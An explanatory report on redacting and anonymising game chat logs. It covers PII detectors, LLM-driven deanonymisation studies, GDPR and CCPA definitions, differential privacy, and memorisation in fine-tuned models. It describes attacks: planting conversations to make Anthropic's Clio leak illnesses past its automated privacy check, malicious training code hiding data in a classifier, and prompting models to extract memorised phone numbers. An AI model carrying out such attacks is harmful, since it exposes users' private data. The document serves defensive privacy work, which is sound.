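Low recall leaves personal data in the log, and low precision damages harmless text. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 weights them equally, although a missed phone number usually does more harm than a needlessly masked word.

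A tool's measured recall also depends on what counts as found. If a tool masks "202 555" in a phone number but leaves "0143", it gets partial credit when researchers count tokens and none when they require an exact match. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter rule that is more sensible for privacy. It counts an identifier as concealed only if the tool masks every mention in the document. If a tool masks four of five mentions of Jasmine's name, recall is 80% by mention but zero by this rule, because anyone reading the log still learns her name.

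The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB) consists of 1,268 court cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators marked the details that someone would have to mask to conceal a particular person's identity, including indirect ones such as a profession. TAB is a good test of anonymization as a whole, but its long, carefully edited judgments have little in common with game chat.

### Results on benchmarks

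Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets. The table compares some of these results with OpenAI's own. Uppala required exact matches, while OpenAI counted tokens.

| Text | Tested by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, invented text in six languages | OpenAI | 94% | 98% |
| AI4Privacy | Uppala | 86% | 85% |
| Kiji, English customer support | Uppala | 46% | 84% |
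| SPY, invented medical questions | Uppala | 32% | 82% |
| Gretel, English financial documents | Uppala | 64% | 49% |

A single headline figure can therefore mislead anyone choosing a tool. The 32% for SPY is partly unfair, because SPY counts only details about the author as personal. A tool that masked Marta's name in her friend's message about chemotherapy would score lower for doing so.

Across several datasets, Privacy Filter's average F1 score was 78 out of 100 for email addresses and 76 for phone numbers, but 49 for postal addresses and 40 for names. Uppala found that Privacy Filter beat Presidio on every dataset of personal data that both were tested on. GPT-4o, now an old model, did better than Privacy Filter on medical, legal and financial text.

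*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with 51 types of personal information in 25 languages. On a sample of 1,000 invented records, the F1 scores were 20 for Presidio, 32 for GLiNER, 51 for Privacy Filter, 60 for GPT-4.1 and 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Privacy Filter was at a disadvantage because it has only eight labels. The tools differed most on partial identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Presidio caught 2% of these, GPT-4.1 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84%. Stronger language models have come out since, so their advantage over fixed rules is probably larger today.

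A little training on the kind of text a model will process can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 score on SPY from 55 to 96 by training it further on a tenth of that dataset's training examples. Uppala found that XLM-RoBERTa, a much older model, outperformed Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on about 500 labelled examples, when Privacy Filter had no further training. A game company could label several hundred lines of its own chat with modest effort, and training on them would help the tool recognise its players' gamertags.

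### Results on real chat

There is little evidence from real conversations, because researchers can rarely share them. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used 100,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, but only to limit false alarms. They set each detector to wrongly report a given type of identifier in at most 0.1% of those conversations, then measured recall on invented text. On AI4Privacy, Privacy Filter caught 95% of phone numbers, their own much smaller model caught 90% and NVIDIA's version of GLiNER caught 81%. For credit card numbers, their model reached 98% and NVIDIA's 69%. Their model covers 12 types of identifier, but not names, usernames or schools.

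Hsu and Berlin also showed how much a score depends on the labels. AI4Privacy labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data to require some supporting context. The same output from their model caught 92% of social security numbers by the new labels and 24% by the original ones.

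The most encouraging recall figure for chat is 98.95%, which *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* reports for a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task, on a collection of chatroom lessons. Teachers and students probably write more carefully than people in the middle of a match, though. *CompanionBench* (2026) used rules, language models and human review to de-identify tens of thousands of real conversations with AI companions. It reports no recall figure, which is reasonable because measuring recall requires someone to find every identifier first.

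### How many identifiers get through

Suppose 1% of the hypothetical platform's 2 million stored messages contain one identifier each, for a total of 20,000 identifiers. A tool with 95% recall would catch 19,000 and miss 1,000.

A person whose messages contain many identifiers is much more likely to be exposed than the 5% miss rate suggests. If the tool misses each identifier independently, the chance that it catches all 20 of one user's identifiers is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 64%. In general, for recall *R* and *k* identifiers, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − *R*^*k*.

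| Recall | Identifiers left in the sample | Chance of at least one miss for a user with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 3,200 | 97% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 64% |
| 99% | 200 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 2% |

The first row uses the recall that Uppala measured on customer support messages. Few players would have 20 identifiers in the sample, since the average player has only 20 messages in total. Those who do are likely to be talkative players, and the log already contains the most about them.

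In practice, misses are correlated, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time. This makes a given user less likely to have any misses, but a user who has one may have 20. OpenAI also warns that Privacy Filter is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data, so players from some countries or language groups would get less protection than the average suggests.

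### Deleting, masking or inventing

Once the tool has found an identifier, the simplest treatment is to delete it, but this can leave a sentence that is hard for an annotator to understand, such as "Is this from?" Replacing the identifier with a label such as NAME shows what kind of detail was removed, and a numbered label such as NAME_1 also shows when two messages are about the same person. *CompanionBench* replaced the names of relatives and friends with their roles, such as "the user's mother".

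Replacing personal details with invented ones keeps the text natural and can hide some of the details the tool misses. A real name left in a log stands out among 50 labels but is hard to pick out among 50 invented names, unless the reader already knows the person. The platform should take invented phone numbers from ranges reserved for fiction, and check invented gamertags against its list of accounts so that it doesn't attribute an insult to a real player.

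*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that the tool Presidio can replace a detail with a code, a blank or a numbered label, but not with consistent invented details of the same type. The paper also notes that substitution can't improve on the detector's recall, because the software replaces only what it has found. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) used a language model to make substitutions in customer service conversations, then counted how many of the original details survived. This count is a useful final test wherever a platform already has a list of the details, such as the names and email addresses in its account records.

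### Checking a sample by hand

Reading a small sample of redacted messages is a weak check for remaining identifiers. If redaction catches 95% of identifiers, one message in 2,000 on the invented platform still contains one. Someone who reads 1,000 random messages has about a 61% chance of finding none, and might wrongly conclude that the log is clean.

A better method is to have people mark the identifiers in a random sample of the original messages, then compare their marks with the tool's. To estimate recall to within about two percentage points, the platform needs roughly 400 identifiers, which means reading 40,000 messages. It can read fewer by oversampling messages that contain digits or phrases such as "add me", as long as it also samples the rest and adjusts the estimate for the uneven sampling. Because the reviewers will read unredacted chat, they should be few and should work for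 the platform.

People make mistakes too, especially with conversation. Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), in *DialogPII*, explain that interruptions, fragments and unguarded remarks make dialogue harder to de-identify than formal documents. Their annotators marked 19 kinds of personal detail in invented conversations, including nicknames, schools and family relationships. Their agreement score was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

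Even established reference labels miss some personal data. When OpenAI checked AI4Privacy's labels, a language model identified about 10,000 personal details that they had left out, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 they examined. In medicine, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) describes the same problem with protected health information (PHI). A platform should therefore have two people label the sample separately, run a second tool over it, and examine every disagreement.

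### The cost of removing too much

As with the abuse classifier, false alarms add up because most messages contain nothing to find. Suppose a detector looks for 12 kinds of identifier and wrongly reports each kind in 0.1% of clean messages, the limit that Hsu and Berlin set for whole conversations. On the invented platform's 1.98 million clean messages, it would make about 24,000 wrong detections, more than the 19,000 correct ones.

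Correct detections can do more damage, because personal details are sometimes what makes a message abusive. In one exchange that Kaushik and colleagues recorded, a player asks another's age, is told "nine" and soon makes a sexual suggestion. If the platform replaces "nine" with AGE, a classifier can't distinguish this from two adults flirting. In other cases, the sign of grooming was a request for a home address or for an account on another service.

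Roblox PII Classifier v2 detects attempts to share or ask for personal information. A training set without any phone numbers or handles would be of little use for it. The surrounding conversation also matters, because people share details such as a username from another platform for many innocent reasons (Roblox, 2025). ROOST, an organisation that distributes open safety tools, reports that Roblox is also publishing a test dataset for this task.

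Insults cause a similar problem. A tool that masks every country turns "go back to Poland" into "go back to PLACE", and one that masks first names removes the insult from "ok Karen". A tool may also remove a slur because it refers to a nationality or religion. Pilán and colleagues similarly criticize ordinary de-identification for masking whole categories, such as all dates, whether or not a particular date helps to identify anyone. For question-answering systems, *CAPID* (2026) proposes masking only the details that are irrelevant to the task.

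Even when a label such as PHONE preserves a message's meaning, a classifier trained on messages containing the label may not recognise real digits in live chat. The platform can avoid this by redacting live messages in the same way before scoring them, or by training on messages with invented numbers instead of labels.

Redaction does the most harm to the detection of the rarest offences. If grooming occurs in one message in 100,000, the sample contains about 20 examples, and removing the decisive detail from five of them loses a quarter of the evidence. To measure the damage, the platform can train one classifier on the original messages and another on the redacted ones, then compare how many offences of each kind they catch in the same set of ordinary chat, since an overall score could hide a complete failure to detect grooming.

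For a harassment and grooming classifier, a sensible treatment might look like this:

| Detail | Treatment | What the classifier can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number, email address, gamertag | Swap for an invented one | Somebody is sharing or requesting a contact |
| Person's name | Swap for the same invented name throughout a conversation | Who is the target |
| Age | Replace with a range, such as "under 13" | Whether a child is involved |
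| School or home address | Replace with a label | Somebody is revealing or asking for a location |
| Slur, or a name used as an insult | Keep | The abuse itself |
| Illness or religion, where no one is being attacked | Replace with something general | Nothing that it needs |

Under the last rule, "Can't do Friday, driving Marta to chemo" could become "Can't do Friday, driving a friend to an appointment". The filter still has the information it needs, but an annotator no longer learns that Marta has cancer.

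## Testing whether people can still be identified

A chat log can still identify someone after software has removed every name, phone number and gamertag. Suppose a player on the invented platform mentions, over several weeks, that the island ferry was late, that she has her driving theory test soon, that her grandmother speaks only Welsh to the dog, and that she can't play until her late shift ends. A redaction tool would leave all these details in. A friend would probably recognise her from them, and a stranger could use them to rule out almost everyone else.

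### Four ordinary clues

The remarks reveal her region, her rough age, a language and her usual playing hours. Suppose each region contains 1 in 50 of the platform's users, each age group 1 in 20, each language 1 in 10 and each block of playing hours 1 in 12. There are then 50 × 20 × 10 × 12 = 120,000 possible combinations. The sample has 100,000 users, an average of 0.83 per combination.

| Clues known | Combinations | Average users in each | Users who share theirs with no one |
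|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 50 | 2,000 | None |
| Region and age | 1,000 | 100 | None |
| Region, age and language | 10,000 | 10 | About 5 |
| All four | 120,000 | 0.83 | About 43,000 |
| All four and a favourite game (1 in 10) | 1.2 million | 0.08 | About 92,000 |

The last column uses the approximation that, with *n* users and *m* combinations, a share *e*^(−*n*/*m*) of users have a combination to themselves. When the average number of users per combination is below one, many users are therefore unique, though not all.

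The calculation assumes that the clues are independent and that users are spread evenly over the combinations, but neither is true of real players. Region partly predicts language, and age partly predicts playing hours. If language followed entirely from region, it would add nothing, and about eight users would fit each of the remaining 12,000 combinations. The uneven spread matters more, because the average overstates the risk to typical players and understates it for unusual ones. Hundreds of teenagers in a large city may play after school, while a 60-year-old who plays at 4 a.m. in a thinly populated region could be the only match after two clues.

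To name a player who is unique in the sample, an attacker still has to find a real person with the same four traits and know that this person is in the sample. If the platform had 2 million players, about 17 would fit each combination of traits, so a guess based on those traits alone would usually be wrong.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 of its users for academic researchers. It had replaced account names with numbers, but each user kept the same number for all three months of searches.

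Within days, reporters at The New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town, houses sold in her neighbourhood and several people with the surname Arnold. She had also looked up illnesses, which she told the reporters she often did for friends. A stranger reading her log might easily have concluded that she was ill herself.

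AOL withdrew the file after about three days, but people had already copied it, and copies still circulate. AOL's chief technology officer resigned. A modern redaction tool would have removed the surname and probably the town, but it would have left the permanent number, which let the reporters combine many harmless searches into a description of one woman.

### What a language model can infer

The reporters had to read the searches and work out what they meant, but language models can now do much of this. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

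To measure such inferences, the researchers took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They spent about 112 hours labelling eight traits by hand, including age, location, occupation and income, and asked nine models to infer the same traits. GPT-4's first guess agreed with 85.5% of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of. It was right 86% of the time about location, 78% about age and 63% about income. The researchers estimate that the models cost 1/100 as much as human labellers and took 1/240 as long.

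A commercial tool then removed places, ages, dates, organisations and other details from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool helped most where people had stated a trait outright, cutting accuracy from 85% to 44%. Where a reader had to infer the trait from context, accuracy fell only from 78% to 64%.

The researchers inferred the labels themselves, and the Reddit users hadn't confirmed them, so the test measures agreement with careful human readers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better. Guessing someone's age and region doesn't identify them, but it supplies the kind of clues used in the calculation above.

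### Matching accounts to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, then tested whether models can complete the identification. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check each identification. They removed names, links and account handles, and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

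A larger experiment tested whether the system could find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45% of the owners' accounts. An older method, adapted from the one researchers used in 2006 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

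People are much easier to identify when they have written more. The researchers also split each Reddit user's posts about films into two artificial accounts and tried to rejoin them. With nine in ten of their matches correct, they rejoined 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These success rates would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn has little reason to be careful in posts, and the models may have seen some of those posts in training. Game chat also contains much less information. The average user in the invented platform's sample has written 20 messages of 3.2 words each, or 64 words in total, many of them about the match. Most such players would be hard to identify this way. A player with 500 messages has written 1,600 words and is at much higher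 risk of being identified, as is anyone who discusses work or family with a chatbot.

Trying to identify everyone in the sample at these prices would cost between $100,000 and $400,000, which would deter most attackers. But a former partner could try to identify one account for only a few dollars.

### The Anthropic interviews

Lermen and colleagues removed the identifying details themselves. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews from which it had removed some identifying details, which made it possible to test data that a company had redacted. Anthropic's AI had asked the interviewees, who included 125 scientists, how they used AI at work.

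*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes an attempt to identify the 24 scientists who had mentioned published work. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, matched six of them to particular publications, at a cost of under $0.50 per interview and taking about four minutes for each. Some of the publications were dissertations with a single author, which identified the interviewee, while others had several authors and only narrowed the search. Two further attempts used the same dataset, and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) describes the later one.

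| Researchers | Interviews they tried | Matches they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who described past research | 9 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 |

The researchers matched about a quarter of the selected scientists but only 3.4% of all interviewees, mainly because a research project is far more distinctive than most jobs. No interviewee confirmed a match, so these figures rest on the researchers' judgement.

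Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the dataset. The company replied that participants had consented to publication of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This is a fair answer if participants understood those terms. But the script for the general workforce interviews had assured people that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which many would take as a promise of anonymity.

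Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew the right answer for each one. The best five of the 15 model set-ups each identified 47–48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of these interviews, all of which at least one set-up had already solved. Masking names with the redaction tool Presidio reduced average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced accuracy to 34%, but made the data partly untrue. The 85% would be lower for a random selection of interviews, but it is strong evidence that masking names does little to protect someone whose story is distinctive.

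### Where European law draws the line

Whether data is anonymous under the GDPR depends on which means of identification are "reasonably likely to be used". The law's preamble lists factors to consider, including cost, time and available technology. When identifying someone took a private investigator several days, the possibility could reasonably be ignored for most datasets. It is much harder to ignore when an AI agent can do it in a few minutes for $4, so the same file can become personal data as models improve.

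A dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, required the Court of Justice to decide whose means of identifying people count. After a Spanish bank collapsed, the SRB collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments, labelled with codes, to the auditing firm Deloitte. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*, Deloitte never received the database that linked the codes to people. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would get their comments.

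According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court held in September 2025 that a personal opinion always relates to the person who expressed it, but accepted that coded data may not be personal data for an outsider. However, the SRB's duty to inform people about who would receive their data depended on what the SRB itself knew when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

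The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, applied this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a vendor that processes data on a company's behalf has to judge the data from that company's point of view. A company that publishes data has to consider the most capable people likely to read it. The EDPB cites an earlier case about a press release, in which the Court considered what investigative journalists could discover.

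For the invented platform's coded messages, this leads to different answers for different holders:

| Who holds the messages | Personal data? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, which keeps the key | Yes | It can link every code to an account |
| A vendor that moderates for the platform | Yes | The platform's point of view applies |
| An independent university without the key | Depends on the messages | Its researchers may be able to identify people from what they wrote |
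| Anyone, after publication | Probably | Skilled searchers and former teammates can read them |

The EDPB's draft guidelines propose three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. No record should stand out as belonging to one person, and nobody should be able to link the data to information about the same person elsewhere or infer something meaningful about an individual from it. Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis. A log in which each player has a permanent code almost certainly fails the first, because no two players who write a lot send the same messages. The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the wording may still change.

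The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR so that information isn't personal data for a company that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. Supporters say this codifies the Court's ruling. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that it would narrow the definition of personal data further than the Court had, and urged legislators not to adopt it. Negotiations were still going on that summer, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026). The existing definition applies until legislators agree.

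### California's definition

California's Consumer Privacy Act exempts "deidentified" information, and its definition depends partly on what the company promises. The information must be such that nobody can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The company must also:

- take reasonable measures to keep it from being associated with a person or household;
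- commit publicly to keeping it de-identified and not trying to re-identify anyone;
- require everyone who receives it, by contract, to follow the same rules.

A university could sign such a contract, but a platform that put its sample online for anyone to download would struggle to meet the last condition. The promises also don't replace the technical test. If a language model can infer a player's home town and age from the messages, the platform has a problem even if every recipient has promised not to ask it to.

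### k-anonymity

People are harder to single out when each of them resembles several others. A table is *k*-anonymous if every person in it shares the same combination of potentially identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 20, an attacker who knows all those details about a person can narrow the search to no fewer than 20 people.

The invented platform could do this by making the four clues coarser. If it merged its 50 regions into 10, its 20 age groups into 5 and its 12 blocks of playing hours into 4, and kept the 10 languages, it would have 2,000 combinations, with an average of 50 players each. It would then have to merge or delete any group with fewer than 20 players. The deleted players would mostly be the unusual ones, and deleting them would protect them but also remove them from the research.

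Belonging to a large group doesn't protect a player's privacy if everyone in it shares the same sensitive detail. If all 20 players in a group have mentioned diabetes, anyone who knows that Jasmine is in the group learns that she has mentioned it too. Players can also be identified by combining two releases that seem safe separately. If one table groups players by region and another groups the same players by age, comparing the two may leave only one player who fits both.

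The greatest difficulty with chat is the text itself. The platform can give 20 players the same age range, but their messages will still differ, so *k*-anonymity works for a table about players but not for their chat log.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from a published result, whatever else they already know. It does this by adding random noise to the result. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

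Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that lets the probability exceed this limit by up to a tiny amount, δ (delta).

Suppose the platform wants to publish how many players in its sample mentioned self-harm, and the true number is 412. One player can change this count by at most 1, so the platform adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, and the random number is within 6 of zero 95% of the time. If the platform draws +3, it publishes 415.

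An attacker might know whether each player except Jasmine mentioned self-harm, and that 411 of them did. An exact count of 412 would then reveal that Jasmine did too. The noisy count of 415 is only *e*^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely if she mentioned it as if she didn't. An attacker who initially saw a 50% chance that she had could raise that estimate to 62%, the highest it could reach with any published noisy count.

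| ε | 95% of the noise is within | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 62% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 99% |

Each published result weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. Ten counts with an ε of 0.5 each give a total of 5, which in the worst case protects Jasmine very little. A platform therefore has to set a maximum total in advance and stop publishing when it reaches that limit. It also has to decide whether to protect each person or only each message. If it counts messages and one player can contribute up to 20, hiding that player takes 20 times as much noise as hiding a single message.

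Differential privacy suits counts of common behaviour much better than counts of rare offences such as grooming, because an error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 412 but makes a count of 3 useless. It also protects only what the platform publishes, so the added noise does not protect users from anyone who reads the original messages, which the platform still holds. Engineers can add similar noise while training a model, but that is a separate technique with its own drawbacks.

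### Clio and reporting on large groups

A company can release descriptions of what large groups of people talk about instead of the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents the system Anthropic built for this. A model first summarises each conversation, under instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group under the same instructions, and another model removes any descriptions that reveal something private.

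A description might be "advice on renting a first flat", listed with the share of conversations it covers. Tamkin and colleagues report that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. They thought formal guarantees such as *k*-anonymity and differential privacy were hard to apply to free text, and relied instead on several imperfect layers of protection.

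Anthropic has begun to let outsiders use the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by three outside research groups, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions for the model to answer about each conversation and received only the group descriptions and percentages. This protects users far better than sending transcripts to a university, but the researchers couldn't check the model's answers against the conversations. Some questions that had worked on public data produced misleading categories.

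In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could get around the layers by adding conversations to the collection. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations and inserted invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted messages designed to make the system reveal that person's illness. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could give a confident answer for 17% of the targets, and all of those answers were right. When it ran on Qwen models, the attacker could do so for 65% of the targets, and nearly all of the answers were right.

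The final automated check did not help. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which they had extracted an illness, and it rejected none. It gave more than half the highest privacy score, since an age, a gender and a symptom each look harmless on their own.

Larger collections were safer, but with 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack on Claude models still worked for 2% of the targets. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders learn a study's dates and questions only afterwards, and planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, might know the design in advance. Both points are reasonable. The attack is a poor way to spy on a random user, but a company shouldn't describe the protection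 as a guarantee.

Google's Urania is a similar system that does offer a mathematical guarantee. According to *SHIP* (2026), it picks the keywords for each group with differential privacy and adds noise to the group sizes. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version with ε = 25, only 48% of the attack's confident answers were right with Claude models, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the figure rose to 65%. The result at ε = 25 is a real improvement, but an ε that large makes the formal guarantee almost meaningless.

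Researchers disagree about how much this protection affects the quality of the summaries. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that used Urania to examine requests for AI images, notes that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a system without such protection. Annamalai and colleagues note that Urania covers noticeably fewer topics. Both can be true, since noise hides small groups first and leaves the common topics clear.

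The invented platform could report on its chat in this way, with a minimum of, say, 100 players per group. It should also check what readers can work out by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The report leaves out the last category because it is too small, but readers can still work out that it contains one conversation.

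### Running a test before release

Before releasing data, a company can ask people to try to identify someone in it. Anthropic did this with the results of its three outside studies, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). It gave the group descriptions to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of credit for Anthropic's AI models. The testers could use anything a member of the public could find. This follows the British regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone but has no inside access.

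The testers identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source program because the group's description had kept some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to require more users per group. The test is good evidence about an outsider who reads the published results, but not about one who plants conversations, since Anthropic had judged that attack impractical.

The invented platform's sample needs a harder test because it contains messages, not just descriptions. A former teammate may pose the greatest risk. Without using a web search or AI, a teammate who remembers one odd sentence can search the sample for it, find the player's code and then read everything else under that code, including messages to other people.

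The platform should decide what counts as failure before the test begins. Naming a player is an obvious failure, but so is narrowing a player's identity to five people if the messages are about suicide. The platform might decide to stop the release if testers identify even one child.

The test also needs known right answers. One way to get them is to ask 300 players for permission to include their redacted messages, then have the testers try to identify those players. For some of the volunteers, the testers should also get a few facts that a friend would know and one or two messages that a teammate might remember. At $1 to $4 per attempt, trying an AI agent once on each of the 300 would cost at most $1,200. The testers should record wrong names as well as right ones, because a stranger who gets blamed for someone else's messages is also harmed.

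If the testers identify none of 300 randomly chosen people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 of the 100,000 users, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing 3,000 people without a match would lower that limit to about 100 users. Volunteers may also differ from other players, so the platform should include some who write a lot, live in small places or speak rare languages.

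California's definition of de-identified data expressly allows a company to try to re-identify people to check whether its own de-identification works. In Europe, the test is a use of personal data, so the platform needs a legal basis, a contract with any outside testers and a date for deleting their notes.

If the test shows that players can still be identified, the platform can switch to codes that change after every match or leave out the players who wrote the most. It can also remove the phrases that identified people, even if they contain no names. Wen and Li used records of earlier attacks to train a small model to find such phrases. Deleting what the model marked, under 3% of the text, reduced the average accuracy of identification to 35%, compared with 62% when they masked names.

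Data that passes the test can also fail it later, as models improve. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people in the same 143 artificial interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. The platform should therefore test with the strongest model it can get and repeat the test at least once a year. Repeating the test is useful only if the platform can still withdraw the data, which it can do when researchers work on its own servers but not once people have downloaded the file.

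## What a trained classifier keeps of the messages

A platform can delete its training sample and still hold some of the messages, because a model's parameters can preserve text from the training data, which researchers call memorisation. Training adjusts the parameters to fit each example, and a phone number follows no general pattern that the model could learn instead of the digits themselves. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common test, which gives the model the first part of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest.

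Suppose the invented platform trains a chatbot on its sample, and one message reads "add me xX_kestrel09 or text 202 555 0143". If the chatbot completes "add me xX_kestrel09 or text" with the right number, anyone who types those words can obtain it, which is called extraction. In membership inference, the attacker already has a message and tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on, so an unusually high probability is some evidence that the message was included.

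### Models that write and models that label

A generative model writes text, so it can repeat what it has memorised. A filter that returns only "harassment" or "harmless" can't print a phone number, whatever its parameters contain, but information can still leak through its scores.

Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, recovered words from a classifier that sorted Reddit posts into 100 forums. They planted a string of ten random words 100 times in the training data for the rarest forum. To find the last word, their software tried every word in the vocabulary and ranked them by the probability the classifier gave to that forum. The right word was among the top 100 in nine runs out of ten, compared with a 0.6% chance by guessing. The attack found the last two words in three runs and never found the last three. With ten copies of the string instead of 100,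 it found the last word in one run.

The attack also worked much better when Elmahdy and colleagues planted similar strings in other forums. The attack would be a poor way to recover a whole phone number from chat, and a platform can weaken it further by returning the label without the probability.

The risk is greater if the filter is a language model that the platform has trained to answer with a label, because anyone who obtains its parameters can still prompt it to write other text. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to sort invented financial documents into 52 categories. Names appeared in the documents but never in the answers it was trained to give. Given the text just before a name, the model completed 3,601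 names correctly, but it had completed 3,402 before fine-tuning, presumably by guessing from the context, so learning to label the documents added little.

Some simpler classifiers can leak more directly because they store a list of words from their training data, which may include "xX_kestrel09". The platform should remove rare entries from this list before sharing such a model.

Training code from an outside vendor is another danger. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) describes malicious training code that hid 70% of a 10,000-document collection in a text classifier's parameters without reducing its accuracy. A platform that uses a vendor's code could therefore leak its chat logs by releasing the finished model, even if the vendor never observed the training.

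### What attackers have extracted

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks on generative models recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, and that later attacks succeeded against commercial chatbots. Those attacks mostly recovered text from the web. Recent work on fine-tuned models is closer to a platform's situation.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four small models, between one and 50 times each. They then prompted each model with the text that came before each address or number. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of those it had seen five times, 64% of those seen ten times and 95% of those seen 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none after ten repetitions but 62% after 50. In a separate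 test with 50 addresses and numbers, Gemma 2 2B reproduced none after one appearance and 90% after ten.

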